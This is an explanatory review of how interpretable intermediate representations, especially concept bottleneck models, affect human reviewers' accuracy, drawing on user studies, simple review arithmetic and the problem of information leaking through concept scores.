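# Interpretable intermediate representations as an aid to human review of machine-learning decisions

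## What a reviewer is shown, and how its usefulness is tested

In machine learning, an intermediate representation is anything a system produces between its input and its decision that a person can read. A program that grades skin lesions may report an irregular border before it reports "melanoma". An email filter may add the tag "time pressure" to a message it files as fraud. Developers use these representations to debug models, satisfy regulators and, very often, help a person review individual decisions.

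A model trained on past examples receives a case and returns an output, which a human reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects. The reviewer has to catch the model's mistakes without overturning its correct answers, and usually has only the case, the output and whatever else the system displays. A display can be assessed on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the output, and on whether people judge the output better when they see it. It can do well on one and badly on the other.

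### Kinds of display

Six kinds of display recur in the research:

- Concept scores are numbers, usually from 0 to 1, with which a model says how far a named property such as "striped chest" is present in a picture. A concept bottleneck model computes its decision from these scores alone, so a reviewer can change a score and get a new decision.
- A segmentation map is an image in which each region has the colour of the tissue or object that the model assigns to it.
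- Tags, also called semantic metadata, are short meaningful labels on an input or a decision.
- Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.
- Summaries and plans condense a longer piece of reasoning, or a course of action, into a few lines.
- Activation descriptions put a network's internal state into words. An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer while processing an input.

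How much a display can reveal about a decision depends on its place in the computation. Some systems compute the decision only from the display, as when a model draws a map and then diagnoses from that map alone. Others produce the display alongside the decision, as when a network has one output for tags and another for the decision. The two outputs share parts of the network and may usually agree, but nothing makes the decision depend on the tags. In a third group, a separate method examines the finished decision and produces a display describing it. Reasoning text fits none of these categories neatly, because the model writes its answer after the text and can draw on both the text and computation that the text leaves out.

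Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use a simpler division, between models built to be readable and "post hoc" methods applied after training. They expect a trade-off between the two. With a model simple enough to read, people can see reliably what it has learned, but it may predict less well on hard material such as images. A post hoc method does not change the model's predictions but may describe them wrongly. Their scheme has no separate category for displays produced alongside the decision, which can look to a reviewer exactly like displays the decision came from.

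Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, give an example of how a post hoc description can go wrong. A common method divides a photograph into segments, paints over some of them and records how the model's output changes. The segments whose loss changes the output most count as important. Their image classifier gave one photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Filling each segment except one with its own average colour lowered the probability only to 77%, but painting them black lowered it to 9%. The average colours had left enough of the outlines visible for the model to still classify the image as an Eskimo dog. A reviewer could not tell from the resulting map of "important" regions how much it depended on the choice of paint.

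### Four things a study can measure

Researchers can test a display by asking people whether they like or trust it, by checking whether people who see it can predict the model's output (a prediction test), by counting how many of the model's errors people find, or by measuring whether people's final decisions improve. Most research on explainable AI does none of this. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with human participants.

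The prediction test gives experimenters control over the task. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people tasks about recommending meals and medicines to imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read a set of if-then rules and predicted the system's recommendation from them. In other rounds they checked a given recommendation against the rules, or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. Newly defined concepts in the rules affected performance more than repeated terms did. This is useful for designing concept displays, but the study tested only how well people can use an explanation when the task requires them to.

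In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a prediction test and a real decision task using the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction test, 183 people guessed the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the photographs.

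In the decision task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and the preference reversed. Of the 65 participants who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% said they trusted the AI more when it gave them. Yet when the AI was wrong, these participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photographs. A designer who relied on people's preferences would therefore have chosen the display with which they caught fewer errors. The prediction test would not have helped the designer choose, because it showed no difference in accuracy between the two displays.

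Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to study the display to complete a prediction test, but when deciding about a plate of food they can skip a demanding explanation and go along with the AI. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud during the decision task, which forces some attention, 8 preferred the photographs, as in the prediction test. The main experiments used online workers judging meals, a setting quite different from a clinic, but both results held when the researchers repeated the experiments.

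Evidence from medicine gives the same reason for caution about trust. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. More trust helps only when the recommendation is correct, and the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

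### The label-only baseline

The meal experiment had two comparison groups, one with no AI and one that saw the AI's answer without an explanation. People with no AI were right 46% of the time, people who saw only the answer 68%, and people who saw the answer with an explanation 74%. (The AI alone would have scored 75%.) Seeing the answer therefore accounted for 22 of the 28 points gained, and the explanation added 6. The group that sees the decision without the intermediate representation is the label-only baseline, and a study needs one to measure what the representation adds. Here that group had only 19 members, so the 6 points are a rough figure.

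Many studies lack a suitable control group. The medical imaging review cites a rise in neurosurgical diagnostic accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the gain may have come from the advice rather than the explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of classification tasks, excluded 82 reports because they had no suitable control group. In the remaining 27 articles, AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, and by 0.09 compared with AI advice without explanations.

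Even that small figure may be too high. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, such as poor randomisation or selective reporting, and found smaller benefits in the sounder studies: 0.28 standard deviations in the high-risk group, 0.11 in the middle group, and 0.05 in the low-risk group, which could be due to chance. The benefit did not differ reliably between highlighted features, similar examples, and explanations of what would have changed the answer. Some of the label-only groups saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, so the baseline varied across studies.

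*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a way to make the comparison without a separate baseline group. Participants see the prediction and its explanation in separate stages, so each participant's answers show what each stage changed.

### The arithmetic of review

For a decision with two possible answers, the effect of review comes down to three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns, and c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Then

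accuracy after review = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the right answers that the reviewer keeps, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer corrects. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The reviewer corrects 8 of the 20 errors but also overturns 10 of the right answers. That leaves 70 + 8 = 78 correct cases, two fewer than with the model alone.

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is larger than ar, which means that c/r must be larger than a/(1 − a). For a model that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must correct errors at more than four times the rate at which they overturn right answers. The reviewer in the example corrects 40% of errors and overturns 12.5% of right answers, a ratio of 3.2. At a model accuracy of 95%, the required ratio is 19. As models improve, reviewers therefore need to be better at telling errors from right answers to avoid lowering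 accuracy. The required ratio is harder to reach when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer who spots an error still has to find the right answer.

A display can change r and c in ways that final accuracy does not reflect. Suppose it makes the reviewer more likely to agree with the model, and halves both. The reviewer now overturns 5 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, so the number of correct final decisions rises from 78 to 79. But the number of model errors the reviewer accepts also rises, from 12 to 16. The display has increased overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, yet a study that reported only accuracy would count it a success.

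The rate of agreement also cannot replace the two shares. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model with 66.7% accuracy whose users follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they depart from the model only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they depart from it only when it is right.

A researcher who knows r and c still cannot tell how the advice affected the reviewer, since a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer may already have known the right one. Some studies therefore record the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four: a person who was right and receives wrong advice can keep their judgement or adopt the advice, and so can a person who was wrong and receives right advice. When the first judgement and the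 advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

Another objection is that reliance shouldn't be scored by outcomes at all. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, they have acted sensibly even in the rare case where it is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather measure whether people defer when the AI has the better expected performance. That is a fair way to judge the reviewer's reasoning, but c is still the measure that matters to a patient whose tumour both the reviewer and the AI missed.

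### When a display makes checking easier

Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the answer is correct. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the route is sound, and work on the maze only if the route runs through a wall. The AI does the slow search and the person does the quick check, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is worse at the task than the person. The check can't show that the AI's answer is wrong, because a faulty route does not prove that no route exists.

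Most explanations in the research report which words or features most influenced the model, but don't let a reviewer check its answer. Highlighting "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted source settles where Einstein was born, but highlighting the enthusiastic opening of a film review doesn't settle whether the review is favourable, since the writer may criticise the film later. When a model errs for a plausible reason, the explanation reassures the reviewer. When it is right for a bad reason, a reviewer who notices either rejects a correct answer or has to start from scratch. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness to the model is largely irrelevant for a single decision. A justification invented after the fact is good enough if it allows a check, while the complete numerical weights of a large linear model are faithful but don't allow one. They accept that faithful explanations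 may matter more for debugging a model or learning how it tends to behave over time.

They support this with a table of 29 task-and-explanation pairings from earlier studies. In all five pairings where the explanation enabled verification, people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and confidence score had produced the same benefit without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but the two authors decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and the results were already published, so the table shows a good fit to past studies more than it tests a prediction.

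Two of those three pairings come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports a separate online study for each of three tasks. Fok and Weld co-wrote it, so the two works are not independent. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that where explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually far better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the two together 74.6%, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised the joint score. They therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the people were about equally good (beer reviews, book reviews and law-school logic questions) and recruited 1,626 participants. Their baseline group saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

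On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People scored 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added. No form of explanation, including those prepared by a human expert, significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI erred, explaining its choice lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there unaided.

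All this fits the verifiability argument, though the logic questions also show a weakness in it. Their explanations were short arguments for an answer, which a reader can check in principle. But the researchers had written an equally fluent argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and a reader who could find the flaws in the bad arguments could probably have answered the question without them. Whether a reader can check an explanation depends on the reader as well as on the display, which makes the verifiability argument harder to test than the maze suggests.

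*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes the hotel-review and sentiment experiments and estimates that ideal use of the explanations could have improved accuracy over the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% and 15% respectively. Most of the gain would have come from helping people use information already present in the text. An alternative to giving people explained advice is to combine human and AI judgments made independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds the combination more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions.

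Broader evidence on people working with AI is mixed. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Gains over unaided people were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, but those experiments also differed in task and participants, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

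Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the usual experiment gives people no chance to learn when to trust an explanation. They reanalysed 74 earlier studies, separating those that told participants the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants beat both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well with a confidence score as with an explanation.

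## Concept labels that a reviewer can correct

A concept bottleneck model bases its decision only on its concept scores, so a reviewer can check several easier questions instead of one hard one. A reviewer who can't identify a sparrow may still see whether its chest is striped, and can correct the score if the model has missed the stripes. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes this ability to correct the model as a key advantage for clinicians. Few experiments have tested whether real reviewers benefit from it.

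### From input to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. Researchers had already used the idea in 2009 to recognise faces and identify animals, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate.

The model has two parts. An encoder, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a list of concept scores, one for each concept. A predictor, f, takes that list and returns the label y:

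y = f(g(x))

The predictor never receives the photograph, so anything in the photograph that affects the label has to pass through the scores.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. Its scores run from −1 (absent) to +1 (present). The predictor multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

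A smaller version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the weights are 2 for a striped chest, 1 for a white throat and −1.5 for a warm-coloured chest, and that a positive sum means Savannah sparrow. The encoder gives a photograph scores of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for these concepts. The sum is

2(−0.5) + 1(0.4) − 1.5(0.2) = −0.9

which corresponds to a 29% probability of a Savannah sparrow, so the model's label is "Le Conte's". A reviewer who can see stripes now sets the striped-chest score to 1. This is an intervention. The encoder does not run again, but the predictor recomputes the sum from the new list:

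2(1) + 1(0.4) − 1.5(0.2) = 2.1

The probability rises to 89% and the label changes to "Savannah".

This works only because the concepts are the predictor's only input. In a network that produces its concepts alongside the decision, the same edit would not change the decision. Koh and colleagues also discuss a mixed design, in which the predictor receives both the image and the concepts. An edit has some effect in that design, but the predictor may still get the error that the reviewer corrected from the image.

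An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect on the model's output doesn't show what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score may improve the model's estimate of the arthritis's severity, but reducing the swelling would not make the arthritis milder.

The display is therefore faithful in one sense, because the label was computed from those scores. But the equation doesn't guarantee that the score named "striped chest" measures stripes. Scores can also carry information that their names don't reveal, a problem called leakage.

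How closely the scores match their names depends partly on training. Developers need examples that carry both concept labels and the correct final answer, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the predictor separately learns to get from the true concept labels to the answer. The two parts work together only once the model is in use.
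- In sequential training, the encoder learns first. The predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, mistakes included, and can adapt to them.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The developer chooses λ. A large value keeps the scores close to the concept labels, while a value near zero lets them drift towards whatever best predicts the answer.

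### Simulated corrections

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. They graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also identified 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, the concept models were less accurate than the ordinary network, which got 17.5% of species wrong, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and 24.0% for the independent model. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists an accuracy gap among the design's basic limitations, along with a tendency of recent versions to bypass the concepts entirely.

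Koh and colleagues studied corrections by replacing the reviewer with a program that supplied the true value of any concept. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. For the birds, the program corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially only after the program had corrected several groups, partly because it chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

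The independent models gained most from corrections. Their predictors had learned from true concept values, the kind of values a correction supplies. Before any correction, they were slightly less accurate than the others on the x-rays, so a developer has to choose between higher accuracy without a reviewer and larger gains from corrections.

In one of the joint models, trained on the x-ray task with λ set to 0.01, the scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and the predictor had learned to use the drifted scores. When the program replaced these scores with the true values, the model's error rose slightly. A radiologist who corrected the scores truthfully would have made the model's predictions worse, with no warning on the screen.

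Accuracy isn't a reliable way to identify such models either. Koh and colleagues also replaced their x-ray predictor, a small neural network, with a simple weighted sum. Accuracy before intervention was similar, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

The simulation was easier than real review in several ways. Unlike a human reviewer, the program never misread a concept or lapsed in attention. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give all members of a species the same concept labels, and they describe the bird results as optimistic for that reason. The x-ray results are more encouraging because most of the concept values came from a single radiologist rather than a panel, and so include some human error. Koh and colleagues took these results as a hint that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but wrote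 that only careful studies with people could establish it.

### Choosing concepts that people can use

Those 112 bird attributes were convenient because the dataset already had labels for them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the available data determine the concepts. Most of the paper concerns post hoc explanations, for which a researcher runs a trained model on a separate set of images with concept labels and looks for concepts that are associated with each output.

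They explained the same scene classifier twice, using a different image set each time. With the ADE20k images, the leading concepts for an ice-hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice-rink". With the Pascal images, they were "plaything" and "road". The leading concepts for a corn field were "field" and "plant" with ADE20k, but included "tire" and "dog" with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, which may explain why "dog" was listed for a corn field. The classifier was the same both times, so a reviewer who took these lists as its reasons would, in part, be reading a description of the image set.

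A bottleneck model does not have this problem, because its concepts are part of the computation, but another finding applies to both kinds of explanation. If a display gives "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" as the grounds for "bathroom", a reader will assume that the model recognised the fixtures and inferred the room. That is plausible only if the fixtures are at least as easy to recognise as the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured ease of recognition with average precision, a score for how well a model picks out the images that contain something, adjusted for how common it is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

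Concepts generally scored lower than the classes. The median score was 7.6% for scene concepts and 37.5% for scenes, and 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. The method may explain part of the gap, because the researchers predicted concepts with a simple classifier added to a network trained for general image recognition, while the species scores came from a model trained on the birds. Koh and colleagues trained their networks directly on the bird attributes and got only about 3% of them wrong.

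That low error rate doesn't fully answer the objection. When every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network can score well by recognising the species first and inferring its wing colour from that. The display would then wrongly present wing colour as a reason for identifying the species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs of scenes. Participants who received concept explanations went through a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were in the picture. As they did this, the software added up the corresponding weights for four possible scenes. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

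| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model output predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

As the list of concepts grew, people overlooked more of them and spent longer on it. For the concept groups, each participant's prediction was taken to be the scene with the highest total from their own markings. The resulting scores barely differ from the score for example images, and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

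The researchers had chosen only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would always lead to the model's output. Someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%, so participants lost the missing third entirely through mistakes in recognising concepts. This is a concern for any display that relies on human correction, because reviewers would pass the same mistakes to the model as interventions.

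Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. The main evidence for this limit is participants' stated preferences, with 82% choosing explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% choosing 64. The recognition results support a shorter list. Because this was a prediction test, it can't show how many concepts help people make better decisions.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues did measure decisions, using only six concepts per task. Across two online experiments, 705 participants each classified ten items. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure", "problem alert" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people judged which of the two sparrows a photograph showed, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers chose contrasting tasks. Most people know what a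 suspicious email looks like but may disagree about whether it conveys time pressure, while most can look for stripes on a sparrow even though few know these birds.

Participants were divided into four groups. The first had no AI support, and the second saw only the model's label. The third saw the label and six boxes, one for each concept, which were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The fourth could also click on the boxes to switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. For every participant, the model was right on eight of the ten items. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

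| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three groups with AI support did significantly better than the group without it, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people working alone, while the label-only group did not. But the concept groups differed from the label-only group by three and four points, well within what chance could produce, so the results don't show that the concepts helped more than the label alone.

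When all participants were included, concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the label alone in either experiment. With about 90 people in each group, a real gain of a few points could have gone undetected. A gain that small would also be consistent with Haag's meta-analysis, in which explanations added little to the advice itself.

On the emails that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label. The overall scores imply that both groups overturned about 13% of the model's right answers, so the first group's extra corrections did not come from general distrust of the model.

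Supporters of concept displays hope for this sort of benefit, but the evidence is thin. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). People with editable concepts had the same information as the fixed-concept group and more, yet did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails. Unaided participants did about as well on them as the fixed-concept group. The boxes may therefore have protected people from a misleading label without making them better at spotting fraud.

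#### Who used the controls

People who could edit concepts changed the ones the model had got wrong more often than the ones it had got right. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%. However, 35% of those who could edit concepts in the sparrow task and 36% in the email task never used the controls.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants in the sparrow task who had never intervened, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%. The label-only group's accuracy was 79%, and the difference was again only narrowly significant (p = 0.049). This is the only comparison in which concepts significantly improved overall accuracy over the label alone.

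Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who click on the boxes may be more motivated than people who don't, and might have done better with any display. Leaving out the inactive participants removes the least engaged third of one group, while the label-only group keeps its least engaged members, who can't be identified because they had nothing to click on. Bogani and colleagues argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails.

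Their supplementary tables weaken that reply. The exclusion raised the odds ratio for a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to the label alone, from 1.15 to 1.41 on the emails and from 1.39 to 1.89 on the sparrows. The rise was larger on the sparrows, but a rise on both tasks is what we would expect if the exclusion simply selected more careful people. Effort may also help more on an unfamiliar task where anyone who looks closely can see the answer. An experiment that required a random half of participants to check every concept would settle the question better than excluding participants afterwards.

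The same objection applies to the finding that sparrow participants were right more often on items where they intervened (88%) than on items where they did not (79%). They chose where to intervene, and may have chosen photographs in which the markings were easy to see. On the emails, accuracy was about the same with intervention (82%) as without it (83%).

Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, on which accuracy went from 60% to 65%. Compared with the label-only group, however, participants who used the controls gained most of their advantage on sparrows that the model had identified correctly. They were right on 91% of these, against 85% for the label-only group, a significant difference. On the model's errors they were right 65% of the time, against roughly 55%, which was not a significant difference. Because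 the model was right on four items out of five, its correct answers account for about five points of the seven-point advantage. The people who used the controls therefore did better mainly by overturning fewer right answers, which is useful, but the design is usually recommended for helping reviewers catch errors.

#### Why the two tasks differed

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept displays help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when users interact with them. The two experiments can't separate the effects of the first two conditions because the sparrow task had both the less familiar subject and the clearer concepts. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand, they agreed on 90% of the judgements for the birds and 74% for the emails.

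The tasks also differ in how much correcting the concepts could improve accuracy. The email model was 92.3% accurate on test emails using its own concept scores, and 93% accurate when the researchers gave its predictor the dataset's concept labels instead, so even a careful reviewer could hardly improve it by correcting concepts. The same substitution raised the sparrow model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. That score overstates the model's ability, because the dataset's labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, and the researchers had picked concepts on which the two species differ. Even so, a correction could do far more for the sparrow label than for the email label, which may explain the results as well as familiarity does.

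The encoders also made many mistakes. The email encoder found only 7% of the messages with a request to open an attachment. When the sparrow encoder reported a striped chest, it was right 54% of the time. Visible mistakes can make a reviewer distrust a model even when its label is right. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows, people with fixed concepts tended to reject correct labels more often as the number of wrong concepts on screen rose, while people who could edit the concepts did not. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the trend within the fixed-concept group was not.

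The display also showed each concept only as a blue or grey box, although the predictor used graded scores, so two items with identical boxes could receive different labels. The instructions warned participants about this. A click moved a score all the way to −1 or 1, and a reviewer who agreed with a weakly detected concept could not strengthen it. These choices kept the controls simple but made the interface somewhat less faithful to the predictor.

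The researchers removed sender addresses from the emails so that participants would have to rely on cues that the concepts covered. This limits how far the results carry over to real work, because a real reviewer would see the address, and a suspicious one is among the best signs of fraud. In the sparrow experiment, the researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check: 130 from the group without AI, 38 from the label-only group, 19 with fixed concepts and 9 with editable ones. If those people were careless, the unaided group lost more careless members than the others did, which would probably make the concept displays look less helpful than they were.

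### Clinicians and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier and smaller studies, one with specialists. Participants could use a slider to set each concept to any value from 0 to 1, and the model's label updated immediately.

In the first study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten skin photographs showed a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model scored each photograph on 22 concepts, including "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten correctly. Some clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a score.

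The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who used the sliders scored 78.6% and the five who did not scored 78.0%. All 12 had access to both the concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show what either one alone added to the diagnosis, or whether the clinicians would have done just as well without the model.

Furby and colleagues also found that clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they did not use the sliders. When they did, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that interventions helped clinicians trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. It could equally mean that clinicians used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

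The second study had 104 participants, most of them university staff or students, who played 15 games of blackjack each. The model read the cards, predicted concepts such as the total value of the player's hand, and recommended a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide. Half of the players had a model with 98.9% accuracy, and the other half had one with 81.3% accuracy, which the researchers had weakened by training it on aces and sevens of a different design. Within each half, players saw the recommendation alone, with concepts, with concepts and sliders, or with concepts, sliders and saliency maps.

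This study had a label-only baseline, and concepts improved on it. With the stronger model, players who saw only the recommendation made the correct move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for players who also saw concepts. With the weaker model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The combined gain was significant in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only (p = 0.042). A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each group had only 13 players.

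Even the best group was about eight points less accurate than its own model. A model that is 98.9% accurate leaves almost nothing to correct, and players would have done better by following every recommendation. Players who had the weaker model and concepts did about as well as that model alone.

Furby and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy among players who used the sliders, compared with either players who had no sliders or players who had them but never moved one. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them.

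Players' moves matched the model's recommendation 86.7% of the time when they intervened, against 77.1% when nobody intervened. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, and warn that players sometimes trusted the model too much. But the measure counts a match with any recommendation the model gave during the move, including those that appeared after the player had changed a concept, so a player who moved the sliders until the advice changed had two chances to match it. When players intervened, 76.7% of their moves matched the original recommendation and 83.3% matched the final one. Some of that increase may come from players whom the new advice persuaded, and some from players who adjusted the model until it recommended what they already wanted to do.

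The most important result for the design is that people's changes to the concepts often made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's own label. In Koh and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, correct concepts led to better labels. The model's diagnoses of the skin photographs were generally no better after people intervened. The stronger blackjack model gave worse recommendations after players changed its concepts, and only the weaker model's recommendations held steady or improved.

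One reason is that people weren't always trying to correct anything. Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 changes in the blackjack study as exploration, because the player chose an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly. Players later undid 60 of the changes. They were using the sliders to find out how the model responded, which is sensible but a poor way to improve a label. By contrast, Koh and colleagues' program entered only true values, and on the x-rays it followed an order worked out in advance from other data.

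The other reason is that people and predictors may weight concepts differently. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and 29 of the players' 243 altered its recommendation. If a dermatologist corrects a feature that matters a great deal in the clinic but has little weight in the model, the diagnosis may stay the same, and the dermatologist may mistake this for evidence that it is sound. Bogani and colleagues told their participants which label each concept favoured but not how strongly, so participants could discover a concept's influence only by clicking on it and seeing what happened.

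## Hidden information in concept scores

A concept score can be accurate and still mislead its reader. Suppose two species of bird both have a striped chest, and a model scores "striped chest" at 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Both scores are above 0.5, so the display correctly shows "present" for both. The predictor computes 20(c − 0.85), where c is the score, and converts the result into a probability that the bird belongs to the first species.

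| Bird | Score | Probability of first species | Probability after a reviewer sets the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First species | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Second species | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The model identifies both birds correctly, but both have stripes, so the presence of stripes can't distinguish them. The predictor uses the difference between their stripe scores, 0.9 and 0.8, which the display doesn't show. If a reviewer sees stripes on the second bird and sets its score to 1, the correction is correct, but the model then predicts the wrong species with 95% confidence. Printing the exact scores would not help much, because most readers would take 0.8 to mean slightly less certainty about the stripes.

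This is leakage, and it probably explains why truthful corrections made one of the x-ray models that Koh and colleagues trained slightly worse.

### Early demonstrations

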